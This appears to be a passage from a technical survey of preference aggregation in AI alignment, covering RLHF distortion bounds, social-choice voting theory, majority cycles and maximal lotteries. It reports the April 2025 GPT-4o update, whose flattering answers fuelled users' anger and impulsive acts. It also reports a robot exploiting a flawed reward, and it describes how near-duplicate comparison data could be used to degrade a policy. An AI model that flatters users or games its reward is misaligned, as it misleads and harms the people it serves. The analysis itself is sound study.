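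Bakshi and Bose give a bound that holds for errors of any shape with a finite spread. It replaces KL with the χ² divergence, the average over the starting model's samples of (π/π₀ − 1)², where π/π₀ is the factor by which training changed a response's probability. The true gain can fall short of the gain in score by at most

s_e · √χ²,

where s_e is the standard deviation of the score's error on those samples. The χ² divergence reacts strongly when a rare response becomes common. In the example with fabrications, at λ = 0.5, KL is only 2.4 but χ² is about 172. The error has a standard deviation of 0.19, so the bound allows a shortfall of 2.49, almost exactly the one that occurs. If s_e is at least as large as the spread of the scores themselves, no policy can guarantee any gain, and the safest choice is not to optimize.

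To use this bound, developers need to know s_e. Bakshi and Bose estimate it by having someone rank 100 pairs of the planner's proposals. The estimate is too optimistic if that person shares the reward model's mistakes. The robot opened the drawer in five of ten runs when the researcher who had labelled the drawer clips also ranked these pairs, and in all ten when the other researcher ranked them.

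### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The updated model's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well in offline evaluations, and users in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released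 the update.

Better statistics would probably not have prevented this, because users may well have approved of the flattering answers when they rated them, and more ratings would have shown the same approval. The ratings measured a reaction to one answer, while the harm came from what people did or believed afterwards. The problem also did not require users to disagree with one another, since a model can flatter each of them differently. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account cannot establish how much of the effect came from the ratings.

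### Distortion

Even if developers had unlimited comparisons of every pair, and people's choices reflected what is good for them, pooling the choices could still lose a great deal when people want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the worst possible loss.

In their model, each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with choice sharpness η. Let U be the average utility of a policy across the population. The distortion of a method is the largest value, over all possible populations, of

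U(best policy) / U(policy the method produces).

A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average utility they could have had. If there is a KL constraint, the best policy has to satisfy it too.

The randomness in people's choices is useful here because it indicates how much they care. In the colour example, suppose the two voters who prefer red get a utility of 1 from red and 0 from blue, while the other three get 1 from blue and 0.9 from red. Red has the higher average utility, 0.94 against 0.6, but blue wins if everyone always chooses their favourite. But with η = 4.6, the three voters who barely prefer blue often choose red, and blue wins only 37% of comparisons.

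Gölz and colleagues give the example of η ≈ 4.6, at which a person would choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. As η grows, choices become more reliable but reveal less about how strongly people prefer one response to another, so the bounds get worse.

### Why no method avoids distortion

Suppose η = 4.6 and there are many responses. About 19% of people get a utility of 1 from one response, a, and 0 from the others. The other 81% get 0 from a and 0.1 from every other response. The first group almost always chooses a, and the second chooses it 39% of the time, so a wins exactly half of its comparisons. Comparisons between any two other responses also split evenly.

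If each person makes only one comparison, the data look like coin tosses, and no method can tell which response is a. A method that guesses will nearly always choose another one, with an average utility of 0.08 instead of 0.19. This loses a factor of 2.3. As the second group's utility of 0.1 shrinks towards zero, with the sizes of the groups adjusted to keep every comparison even, the factor approaches

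c = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large.

The table gives the bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove and their values at η = 4.6. The value for RLHF under a KL constraint comes from adjusting their construction to this η. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no alternative beats on average, and Nash learning trains a policy towards one. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

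| Method | Worst-case distortion | At η = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least c, about η/2 | at least 2.3 |
| Maximal lotteries | exactly c, about η/2 | 2.3 |
| Nash learning under a KL constraint | exactly c, about η/2 | 2.3 |
| Borda count, or RLHF without a KL constraint | between about η and order η² | between 3.1 and 5.5 |
| RLHF under a KL constraint | at least exponential in η | at least 10 |
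| RLHF, compared pairs drawn in a correlated way | unbounded | unbounded |

None of the finite upper bounds depends on the number of candidate responses. This matters when a model writes the candidates, because the classical bounds, which assume that people always choose their favourite, grow with the number of candidates or are infinite.

The proof for maximal lotteries replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Let ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η. For a person who prefers x to y, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope 1/4. For a person who prefers y, it lies below a line of slope ℓ. Averaging over everyone gives

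P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ η · (U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y)).

A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, so U(lottery)/4 − ℓ · U(best) cannot be negative. The best policy's utility is therefore at most c = 1/(4ℓ) times the lottery's. The same proof works under a KL constraint, as long as the policy and those it is compared with all satisfy the constraint.

The Borda count compares the winner and the best response only through their results against the sampled responses. The proof therefore has to use the inequality twice, which gives an upper bound of c². Gölz and colleagues do not establish where the true figure lies between η and η².

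### How a KL constraint can make the loss exponential

A KL constraint is meant to prevent damage, but it can confine a policy to responses that the reward model has put in the wrong order. With numbers chosen for η = 4.6, the construction by Gölz and colleagues looks like this:

| Group | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% of people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

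Response c has by far the highest average utility, but the starting model almost never writes it and the KL constraint keeps it rare, so the choice is effectively between a and b. The starting model writes these two equally often. Response a has an average utility of 0.0985, compared with 0.015 for b, and wins 60% of their direct comparisons.

Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons involve c. Both a and b usually lose to c, but b beats it 2.47% of the time, because of the small group that loves b, while a beats it 2.30% of the time. When c makes up more than 98.4% of the samples, this difference outweighs the direct comparisons between a and b, and b gets the higher Borda score. RLHF then moves almost all of the probability to b, and average utility is less than a sixth of what it would have been with a.

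In the general proof, most people get 1/η from a, and the small group's share is 10/(10 + e^η). The ratio of the two utilities is then e^η/(10η), so the loss grows exponentially and reaches a factor of about 220 at η = 10. Without the KL constraint, the policy would move to c, and this problem would not arise.

Gölz and colleagues remark that c need not be an unusually common response, since copying it many times and sampling all responses equally often has the same effect. In the example above, 123 copies are enough. A party that controls the comparison data could therefore use near-copies to make a policy almost useless to most people, not just to change which of several good responses wins. The clone-robust weighting described earlier would prevent this if the copies were close together in the embedding. With equal weights for a, b and c, the direct comparisons dominate and a comes out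 ahead.

### A chain of small majorities

RLHF can do even worse when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues divide the population into three equal groups and build a chain of responses. The first response gives everyone a utility of 1/3. To make each new response, they reduce to zero the utility of the group that currently has the most, and raise the utility of the other two just enough for the new response to win a narrow majority of choices over the previous one.

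At η = 5, the first step lowers one group's utility by 0.333 and raises that of each of the other two by 0.155. The new response wins 50.9% of comparisons, although average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.325. It wins because the logistic curve flattens as differences grow, so the one large loss affects the win rate less than the two moderate gains combined. Later steps work the same way, and average utility eventually approaches zero.

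If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in this chain, the fitted scores rise from each response to the next, and RLHF selects the last one, which is worth almost nothing to anyone. Comparing the first and last responses directly would reveal the error, because about 84% of choices would favour the first, but the data contain hardly any such comparisons.

Leaderboards can have correlated pairs too. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, but they do not claim that Arena's data come close to the unbounded case.

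### From worst cases to ordinary training

These lower bounds rule out a good guarantee for RLHF, but they do not show how often it fails badly. The exponential example needs a response that dominates the comparisons but hardly ever appears in the starting model's output. If the comparisons came from the starting model's own samples, as in the standard procedure, c would be rare in the data and a would win. Gölz and colleagues have not determined the worst case under this procedure and know only the lower bound of about η. The mismatch is more plausible when developers reuse comparisons of other models' responses, which they may do to save money.

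A method with a better guarantee can still do worse on some populations. When the candidates are the first two responses in the chain and a third that gives everyone nothing, a maximal lottery chooses the second response, which has lower average utility than the first. The Borda count chooses the first once the useless response makes up more than about 13% of the samples. The difference is small, but the example shows that the table ranks methods only by their worst cases.

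The guarantee for Nash learning also depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption about individuals. If people choose inconsistently because they are tired or careless, we can infer little from their mistakes about how much they care, and the bound no longer applies. The guarantee also assumes that the policy can take any form on each prompt and that the win rates are known accurately. Nash learning estimates these win rates from people's choices, so it too can go wrong on responses nobody has compared.

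A policy can also do well on average but badly for some users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether one policy can achieve the optimal guarantee for several predefined groups at once, including overlapping groups, without much more data or computation.

Asking each person for more than one comparison could reduce the loss itself. In the coin-toss example, someone who chooses a over one response will probably choose it over another, and this pattern would reveal the group that loves a. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. Developers could then optimize average utility directly, or an objective that gives more weight to people who would otherwise do badly. Maximal lotteries and the Borda count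 use only the overall win rates, so the limit of about η/2 still applies to them however many comparisons each person makes.

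## Proposals revised round after round

In repeated training, the winner of one round of comparisons becomes the starting point for the next, and the optimizer searches for something people prefer to it. Political scientists began analysing this kind of process in the 1970s, using models of parties that revise their platforms from one election to the next. In some of their models a series of majority votes can end almost anywhere, while in others it moves towards the centre of opinion. The outcome depends on what the proposers want and on how reliably voters choose.

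### How majority votes can lead anywhere

Suppose each proposal is a point in a plane, with axes such as the tax rate and military spending. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever proposal is closer to it. Three voters, P, Q and R, have ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). A proposer who knows their preferences puts forward one proposal at a time, and the voters choose between it and the current winner by majority vote.

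| Proposal | Distance from P | Distance from Q | Distance from R | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | starting point |
| (2.9, 2.9) | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | Q, R |
| (2.9, −2.8) | 4.03 | 3.01 | 7.39 | P, Q |
| (6.7, 1) | 6.77 | 2.88 | 7.34 | Q, R |
| (−6.6, 1) | 6.68 | 10.65 | 7.25 | P, R |
| (2.9, 10.5) | 10.89 | 10.56 | 7.12 | Q, R |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one, yet all three voters prefer the starting point, (1, 1), to the last one. If the proposer now puts forward (1, 1) again, it wins unanimously and completes a majority cycle.

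To find each step, the proposer draws a line through two voters' ideal points and reflects the current winner across it. The mirror image is as far from those two voters as the current winner is, so a proposal just short of the mirror image is slightly closer to both. By choosing the right pair of voters each time, the proposer can move outwards without limit. Once the current winner is far enough from everyone, all three voters prefer whatever target the proposer chose, so the proposer can propose it next.

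McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that such a path exists between any two points when the space has at least two dimensions and no proposal is unbeaten. Unbeaten proposals are very rare in two or more dimensions. In a plane with an odd number of voters, one exists only if all median lines (lines with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side) pass through the same point. On a single dimension, the median voter's ideal point is always unbeaten, so the theorem does not apply.

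McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result from voters who judge proposals by distance to voters with any continuous utilities, as long as no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The sequence of proposals can still end at one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

### Limits on the proposer

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists what the proposer needs. The proposer must know everyone's preferences. Voters must notice tiny differences between proposals and always vote for the one closer to their own preferences, without looking ahead. There can be no limit on the number of proposals or on how much they differ. In many parliaments the last vote includes the status quo, so the proposer can only reach proposals that beat the status quo directly.

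Even with all these advantages, moving away from the centre is slow. Feld and colleagues measure this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. In the example, it is the circle inscribed in the triangle of ideal points, with a radius of 1.17. A winning proposal can be at most two yolk radii (here 2.34 units) further from the yolk's centre than the proposal it beats, though it can be any distance closer. The smaller the yolk, the more rounds of voting it takes to move outwards, and the path often has to swing back and forth across the plane, as it does here between (6.7, 1) and (−6.6, 1).

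The process can stop if voters resist small changes. Tovey (1992), in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, assumes that voters support a new proposal only if it is closer to their ideal point than the current winner by more than ε. If ε is more than twice the yolk's radius r, there are no cycles, because each successful proposal is closer to the yolk's centre than the one it replaces by at least ε − 2r. Starting at a distance d from the centre, the process reaches an unbeaten proposal in at most (d − r)/(ε − 2r) votes, rounded up. With ε = 3, it takes at most 13 votes from (2.9, 10.5).

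### Challengers who want as many votes as possible

In 1977 Gerald Kramer reached a much more reassuring result with the same kind of voters. *Repeated Downsian Electoral Competition* (Duggan and Fey, 2006) describes his model, in which two parties care only about winning office. The party in power keeps its platform, and the challenger chooses the platform that wins the most votes against the incumbent's, without considering later elections. Kramer proved that the winning platforms move towards the minmax set, which contains the platforms whose worst defeat is smallest.

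The main step of the argument is that each election brings the winner closer to every point in the minmax set, as long as the incumbent is outside it. Suppose the challenger's proposal y beats the incumbent x with more votes than any proposal could win against w, a point in the minmax set. The voters who prefer y all lie on y's side of the line halfway between x and y. If w lay on x's side or on the line itself, moving w slightly in the direction from x to y would produce a proposal that all those voters prefer to w. That proposal would then win more votes against w than any proposal can, so w must lie on y's side, which means y is closer to w than x was.

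For the three voters above, the minmax set is the triangle whose corners are their ideal points. Any point outside the triangle can lose all three votes to some proposal, but no point inside it can. From (2.9, 2.9), just outside the triangle, Kramer's challenger would choose a proposal such as (2, 2), which all three voters prefer. McKelvey's proposer instead chooses (2.9, −2.8), which wins only two votes but leads further out.

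McKelvey's and Kramer's results both assume that voters always choose the closer proposal, but they differ on the proposer. McKelvey's proposer is aiming for a particular outcome, controls the whole sequence of proposals and needs only a bare majority each time. Kramer's challengers compete for votes and consider only the next election. In AI training, a developer who decides which responses people compare, and in what order, is like McKelvey's proposer. An algorithm that maximizes the new model's win rate against the previous one is more like Kramer's challengers.

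Tovey points out two weaknesses in Kramer's result. First, if y wins the most votes against x, so does the point halfway between them, because it keeps all of y's supporters. A cautious challenger can therefore take smaller and smaller steps, and the process may stop short of the minmax set. Second, the process can leave the set after reaching it. In the example, no challenger can win more than two votes against (1, 1). The point (2.9, 2.9) wins two, so a vote-maximizing challenger might choose it even though it lies outside the triangle.

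The result also depends on parties and voters being short-sighted. Duggan and Fey let both anticipate later elections and prove that if voters care more about the future than the present, every possible sequence of winning platforms can occur in some equilibrium, because parties and voters can respond to a party that departs from the expected sequence.

### Voters who choose with some randomness

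The voters in both models switch completely from one proposal to another when the second becomes even slightly better. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing a proposal rises gradually as it improves. Peter Coughlin and Shmuel Nitzan studied elections of this kind in *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima* (1981). According to a survey by Duggan (2004), *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, voter i in their model has a positive utility wᵢ for each proposal and chooses x over y with probability

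wᵢ(x) / (wᵢ(x) + wᵢ(y)).

Two parties that each maximize their expected votes then end up at the same platform, the one with the largest product of the voters' utilities. Economists call this product Nash welfare.

Setting wᵢ(x) = exp(η · u(i, x)) turns this formula into the Bradley-Terry model with choice sharpness η. The product of the wᵢ(x) is then exp(η · Σᵢ u(i, x)), so the platform that maximizes Nash welfare under w also maximizes average utility under u.

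The same link appears when a challenger makes a small change to the current winner. With n voters, the challenger x can expect the following share of the votes against y:

V(x | y) = (1/n) · Σᵢ σ(η · (u(i, x) − u(i, y))).

Differentiating with respect to the challenger's position gives

∇V(x | y) = (η/n) · Σᵢ σ′(η · (u(i, x) − u(i, y))) · ∇u(i, x).

When the two proposals coincide, every difference in utility is zero. The slope σ′(0) is 1/4 for all voters, and therefore

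∇V = (η/4) · ∇U,

where U is average utility. The direction in which a challenger gains votes fastest is thus the direction in which average utility rises fastest. If challengers keep making small changes that win more than half of the votes, they climb average utility.

This works because the more a voter cares about a small change, the more their voting probability shifts. But if voters differ in choice sharpness ηᵢ, each voter's gradient is weighted by ηᵢ, so the process increases a weighted average of utilities that favours the most decisive people. Duggan likewise warns against treating the platform that maximizes the sum of utilities as morally best, since the scale of those utilities comes only from choice probabilities.

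### Small steps and large jumps

For larger changes, the logistic curve flattens, which is how the chain of small majorities in the previous section could win votes while lowering average utility. Write Δu for a voter's change in utility. Expanding the curve gives

V − 1/2 ≈ (η/4) · mean(Δu) − (η³/48) · mean(Δu³).

The first term has the same sign as the change in average utility. The second can have the opposite sign, but it shrinks much faster as the step becomes smaller.

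The three voters in the plane illustrate this. Suppose each voter's utility is minus the squared distance from their ideal point. Average utility is then highest at the mean of the ideal points, about (1.33, 1.33). With η = 2, a challenger at (1.4, 1.4) wins 49.8% of the expected vote against it. A challenger at (2, 2) wins 57%, although average utility is 0.89 lower there. Q and R each gain 0.89, which makes them much more likely to vote for the challenger. P loses 4.44, but P's chance of voting for the challenger can't fall below zero. When choices are less reliable, with η = 0.5, the same challenger wins 44%.

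Taking smaller steps avoids such losses but makes each improvement harder to detect. If a change raises the expected share from 50% to 51%, it takes about 10,000 votes for that gain to equal two standard errors.

Climbing in small steps can also end at a local maximum, a proposal that is better than its neighbours but worse than something further away. Coughlin and Nitzan's other 1981 paper, *Directional and local electoral equilibria with probabilistic voting*, gives general conditions for local equilibria in any number of dimensions, without assuming that utilities are concave.

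A global result follows if we also assume that the set of possible proposals is convex and that exp(η · u(i, x)) is a concave function of x for every voter. Against any fixed opponent, a voter's chance of choosing x is then concave in x, and so is V. Let x* be the proposal with the highest average utility. At x*, no direction raises average utility, so none raises V either. Since a concave function lies below its tangent, no challenger can win more than half the expected vote against x*.

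This condition is very hard to satisfy when choices are reliable. For utility equal to minus the squared distance, it holds only within 1/√(2η) of a voter's ideal point. A voter would choose their ideal point over a proposal at that distance only 62% of the time. The condition therefore guarantees a global result only if every voter finds every possible proposal nearly as good as their favourite. It is sufficient but not necessary, so x* may be unbeaten even where the condition fails.

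The reassuring result no longer holds when voters' choices become almost certain. Duggan reports that the parties then have no equilibrium with fixed platforms, even on a single dimension, though equilibria with randomized platforms still exist.

Coughlin (1982), in *Pareto optimality of policy proposals with probabilistic voting*, proved that when voters' choices involve some randomness, a challenger who maximizes expected votes never offers a proposal if another is better for some voters and worse for none. Switching to the better one would raise some voters' chances of supporting the challenger and lower nobody's. The winning proposals in a series of elections therefore never have this defect, except possibly the initial status quo, even if the winning proposal keeps changing. McKelvey's proposer can lead voters to proposals with this defect because that proposer is not trying to maximize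 votes.

### Small changes to a policy

It would be easy to conclude that training a language model in small steps also climbs average utility. But a small change to a policy is not the same as a small change to a response. If the policy π competes with its previous version π₀, its expected win rate is

Σ_y π(y) · Σ_z π₀(z) · P(y ≻ z) = Σ_y π(y) · B(y),

where B(y) is the Borda score of response y against samples from π₀. Moving a small amount of probability from response a to response b changes the win rate in proportion to B(b) − B(a). However small that amount is, people still compare two complete responses, and these may differ greatly in utility.

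Small training steps therefore favor responses with higher Borda scores, which depend on the mix of samples, as the red, green and blue example showed. They also favor responses with higher average utility if each person's utilities for the sampled responses differ by much less than 1/η. In that case, P(y ≻ z) is approximately 1/2 plus η/4 times the difference in average utility between y and z, so the Borda score and average utility rank the responses the same way, except for near ties.

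The political result applies more directly to a system that edits one text and asks people to choose between the old and new versions. Even there, "small" refers to utility rather than wording.

### Models retrained on selected outputs

Models can also change from round to round because developers train them on the outputs of earlier versions. The public filters these outputs by sharing and upvoting some of them, which then enter the next model's training data, and the developer filters that data too. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop with these two filters.

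Each round begins with the current model's distribution of outputs, p. The owner draws K outputs and selects one, with probabilities proportional to exp(r_O), where r_O is the owner's reward for an output. This changes the share of an output x from p(x) to p(x) · H(x), where

H(x) = the average of K · exp(r_O(x)) / (exp(r_O(x)) + Σ_j exp(r_O(Y_j)))

over K − 1 other outputs Y_j drawn from p. The owner trains the next model on these selections. The public then chooses among the new model's outputs in the same way, using its own reward r_P, and its selections join the dataset.

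With K = 2, H(x) is twice the chance that x wins against a random output, so each round multiplies an output's share by twice its Borda score under the owner's preferences. Small advantages therefore compound over successive rounds. Suppose two outputs are equally common and the owner selects the better one in 55% of direct comparisons. If only this filter operates, the better output's share rises from 50% to 52.5% after one round and passes 99% after about 45 rounds.

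Falahati and colleagues find three long-run outcomes, depending on which outputs each side likes best:

- If both sides have the same favourites, only those outputs survive, in the proportions in which the first model produced them. If there is a single favourite, the model ends up producing nothing else.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared favourites survive.
- If they have no favourites in common, only the owner's favourites survive, and among these the ones the public likes best.

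The last outcome gives the owner priority, but this depends on how the public's selections enter the next round. Suppose each new round started from exactly the outputs the public had selected. With large pools, each round would multiply an output's share by exp(r_O) and then by exp(r_P), up to a constant. The order of the filters would not matter, and the outputs with the highest sum r_O + r_P would survive. If the owner's rewards for three outputs were 1, 0.8 and 0 and the public's were 0, 0.8 and 1, the second output would win, whereas under Falahati and colleagues' theorem the first output, the owner's favourite, wins.

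The analysis instead assumes that each new model exactly matches the owner's selections. On its own, this assumption would give the public no influence on the next model, so any influence must come through the growing dataset. The owner's priority is therefore best understood as a property of one way of building the loop, not of every process in which a developer filters first.

### An impossibility result for the loop

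Falahati and colleagues also prove that, when the two sides' favourites are not identical, the loop cannot meet three conditions together:

- Outputs that only the owner likes best and outputs that only the public likes best both keep a positive share of the model's output in the long run.
- Swapping the owner's rewards with the public's leaves the long-run outcome unchanged.
- The outcome does not depend on the first model, provided that it could produce every output.

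The theorem assumes that both sides select by the formula above, that their rewards are continuous and fixed, and that each model reproduces its target distribution exactly. Outputs selected in earlier rounds also come to dominate the dataset.

Falahati and colleagues conclude that designers must choose which of the three goals to give up, but their other results imply that designers have less choice. Whenever the owner and the public have different favourites, the outputs that only the public likes best disappear, so the loop always fails to meet the first goal. Giving the owner more influence or accepting dependence on the first model would not bring those outputs back. Preserving them requires a different mechanism, such as adding fresh human data or reserving a share for each side.

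They tested the theory with points in a plane and with short texts. In the plane, each side gave the highest reward to points inside its own circle, and a simple statistical model learned from the selected points for 100 rounds. The points gathered where the circles overlapped, whether fully or partly. When the circles were separate, the points gathered in the part of the owner's circle that the public preferred.

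In the text experiment, Falahati and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the preferences of two sides, the owner and the public, about the number of words in its output. When both sides wanted four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When their ranges did not overlap, the average also settled at around four. The paper gives the public's range as five to six words, but gives the owner's as one to three in one place and three to four in another. An average of four would fit the owner's priority if the owner's range was three to four, but would look more like a compromise if it was one to three, because four would then fall between the two sides' ranges.

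### How common majority cycles are

A process that always replaces the current winner with something a majority prefers can continue forever only if there is a majority cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles are almost certain when there are many responses. For at least three annotators and n responses, the chance of at least one cycle is at least

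1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance approaches one as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues describe it as growing with the number of annotators, but the theorem does not show that.

When every ranking is equally likely, we can explain the exponential rate by dividing the responses into separate groups of three. In a random ranking, the order within one group is independent of the order within another. Three annotators can rank a group in 216 ways, 12 of which produce a cycle, so each group has a 1 in 18 chance of one. For n responses, the chance that no group has a cycle is therefore (17/18)^(n/3), which is about 0.3% when n is 300.

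At least one cycle is then almost certain, but on average about 94% of groups of three responses have none. A reward model could rank most responses consistently with the majority and still fail to capture the preferences exactly. Liu and colleagues also simulated every possible division of a population among the six rankings of three responses and found a cycle in about 6% of cases.

A cycle among weaker responses also does not necessarily keep revision going. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all. Once the fourth becomes the current winner, none of the other three can replace it. For repeated revision, whether a Condorcet winner exists therefore matters more than whether there is a cycle. Under the same assumptions, the probability that one exists also falls towards zero, but more slowly. With three annotators, it falls roughly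 as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about a tenth as likely.

All these results assume that annotators draw their rankings independently at random. Liu and colleagues allow some responses to be more popular than others, but only by a factor that stays bounded as the number of responses grows. Real annotators often agree that one answer is correct and another is nonsense, which makes cycles rarer. The theorem is therefore most relevant to prompts where many answers are about equally good or people's tastes differ widely.

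Evidence from real data is less direct. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the voters were performance measures, such as accuracy, running time and output length, and the candidates were whole models. For each subject, the search checked every set of three measures for any three models that formed a cycle. With so many combinations, a cycle is much easier to find than in a single fixed vote. Measures such as speed and accuracy also conflict more systematically than people's judgments of an answer necessarily do.

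In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the part of the loss that no single score could remove grew as the representation became finer. This is consistent with hidden cycles but does not show how many there are, because a single score can also fail to fit preferences that contain no cycle. For example, if 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, there is no cycle, but Bradley-Terry scores that match the first two figures predict 69% for the third. Counting cycles in people's preferences over model responses would require several judgments of every pair in a group of responses to the same prompt, which most preference datasets lack.

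## Maximal lotteries and training by self-play

In a majority cycle, every option loses to some other option, so no single choice is safe from replacement, but a random choice among the options can be. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no single option or other distribution beats on average in majority margins. A language model's policy is already a distribution over responses, so developers can train it towards a maximal lottery.

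In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Brandl, Brandt and Seedig credit Germain Kreweras with proposing maximal lotteries in 1965 and Peter Fishburn with studying them independently and in more detail in 1984. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have rediscovered them since, so they also go by names such as "minimax winner" and "von Neumann winner".

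### Solving a cycle by hand

Let M(x, y) be the majority margin of x over y. If we draw x from a lottery p and y from a lottery q, the expected margin of p over q is

Σ_x Σ_y p(x) · q(y) · M(x, y).

The lottery p is maximal if this number is not negative for any q. Checking p against each single option is enough, because the expected margin against a mixture is an average of the margins against its parts.

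Finding a maximal lottery is the same as finding a safe strategy in a game. Two players each name an option, and the second pays the first the majority margin of the first player's option over the second's. Because one player's gain is the other's loss and both have the same choices, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that each player has a randomized strategy that doesn't lose on average, whatever the other player does. These strategies are the maximal lotteries, so at least one always exists.

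The 23-voter cycle from the first section has unequal margins. Each row of the table gives one option's margins, in votes.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | −7 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| C | +7 | −3 | 0 |

Suppose the lottery picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. It must not lose on average to any of them, so

- against A, 7c − b ≥ 0,
- against B, a − 3c ≥ 0,
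- against C, 3b − 7a ≥ 0.

The first condition requires b to be at most 7c. The second requires a to be at least 3c, and the third then requires b to be at least 7c. So b equals 7c and a equals 3c. The probabilities are 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C, or about 27%, 64% and 9%. C has the lowest probability even though it is the Borda winner on this profile. In any three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

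Kreweras's version counted only the direction of each majority, which would give each option a probability of one third. Fishburn allowed other ways of counting, such as cubing the margins, which would raise B's probability to 92%.

A maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner all the probability, so it randomizes only when there isn't one. Even then it usually mixes few options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which, on average, fewer than four had positive probability. The maximal lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd.

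### Rare rivals count as much as common ones

Under reward learning, the choice between red and blue depended on the comparison distribution, but the definition of a maximal lottery does not include that distribution. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so the lottery selects blue with certainty, whether green makes up 1% or 90% of the samples. The guarantee holds against every option in the game, however often the model generated it, provided the win rates are known.

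An option with no chance of winning cannot be a spoiler. If it is removed, the lottery still beats or ties every remaining option on average, so it is still maximal. A new option can stop the lottery from being maximal only by beating it on average.

Options that do have a chance of winning can still change the result by withdrawing. If C withdraws from the 23-voter cycle, A beats B by 12 to 11, and A's probability rises from 27% to 100%. C therefore has a reason to withdraw if it strongly prefers A to B. By Rodríguez-Álvarez's theorem on lotteries, only random dictatorships rule out such incentives on every slate, so a case like this had to exist.

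### The axioms and exact clones

Brandl and colleagues show that two conditions uniquely determine maximal lotteries. Population-consistency requires that if two separate electorates choose the same lottery, their combined electorate chooses it too. Composition-consistency, introduced earlier for single winners, requires the rule to treat a set of clones as one option, then divide that option's probability among the clones as it would if they were the only options.

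**Theorem.** Among probabilistic rules that meet some basic conditions, only the rule that returns all maximal lotteries is both population-consistent and composition-consistent.

The basic conditions include treating voters alike, respecting unanimity between two options, responding continuously to changes in the electorate, and returning a single lottery on almost every profile. It is easy to show that maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency. Merging two electorates averages their margins, so a lottery that is unbeaten in both is also unbeaten in the merged electorate. Proving that no other rule satisfies all the conditions takes up most of the paper.

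Without lotteries, the two conditions conflict. The Borda count is population-consistent but sensitive to clones, while Ranked Pairs is unaffected by clones but isn't population-consistent. Random dictatorship is population-consistent and prevents clones from changing the other candidates' probabilities, but it can divide probability among the clones in the wrong proportions.

Adding a clone of C to the 23-voter cycle illustrates the second condition. Every voter ranked the clone just below C, and under Copeland's rule its addition changed the winner from A to B. In the maximal lottery, A and B stay at 3/11 and 7/11, and C keeps its 1/11 because everyone prefers it to the clone. If voters had split evenly between C and the clone, any division of the 1/11 between them would have been maximal, but A and B would still have kept their shares. Those shares would stay the same however many clones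 of C were added.

The original theorem describes an electorate by the fraction of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend it to finite electorates and weaken the continuity condition. Their version still requires infinitely many possible options. If there are finitely many options but at least five, other rules can satisfy both axioms, although every lottery they return is approximately maximal. There are finitely many texts up to a fixed length, so for a language model the theorem strictly gives only this approximate version.

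### Nash learning from human feedback

A linear program can compute a maximal lottery from a table of margins, but nobody can write out such a table for every possible response. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, approach the lottery by training instead:

1. Train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a random person prefers the first. It can begin as a language model with instructions to compare two answers, and then learn from people's choices.
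2. Let the current policy write one response to a prompt and an opponent policy write another.
3. Reward the current policy's response with its predicted probability of winning, and apply a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
4. Update the policy, then the opponent, and repeat.

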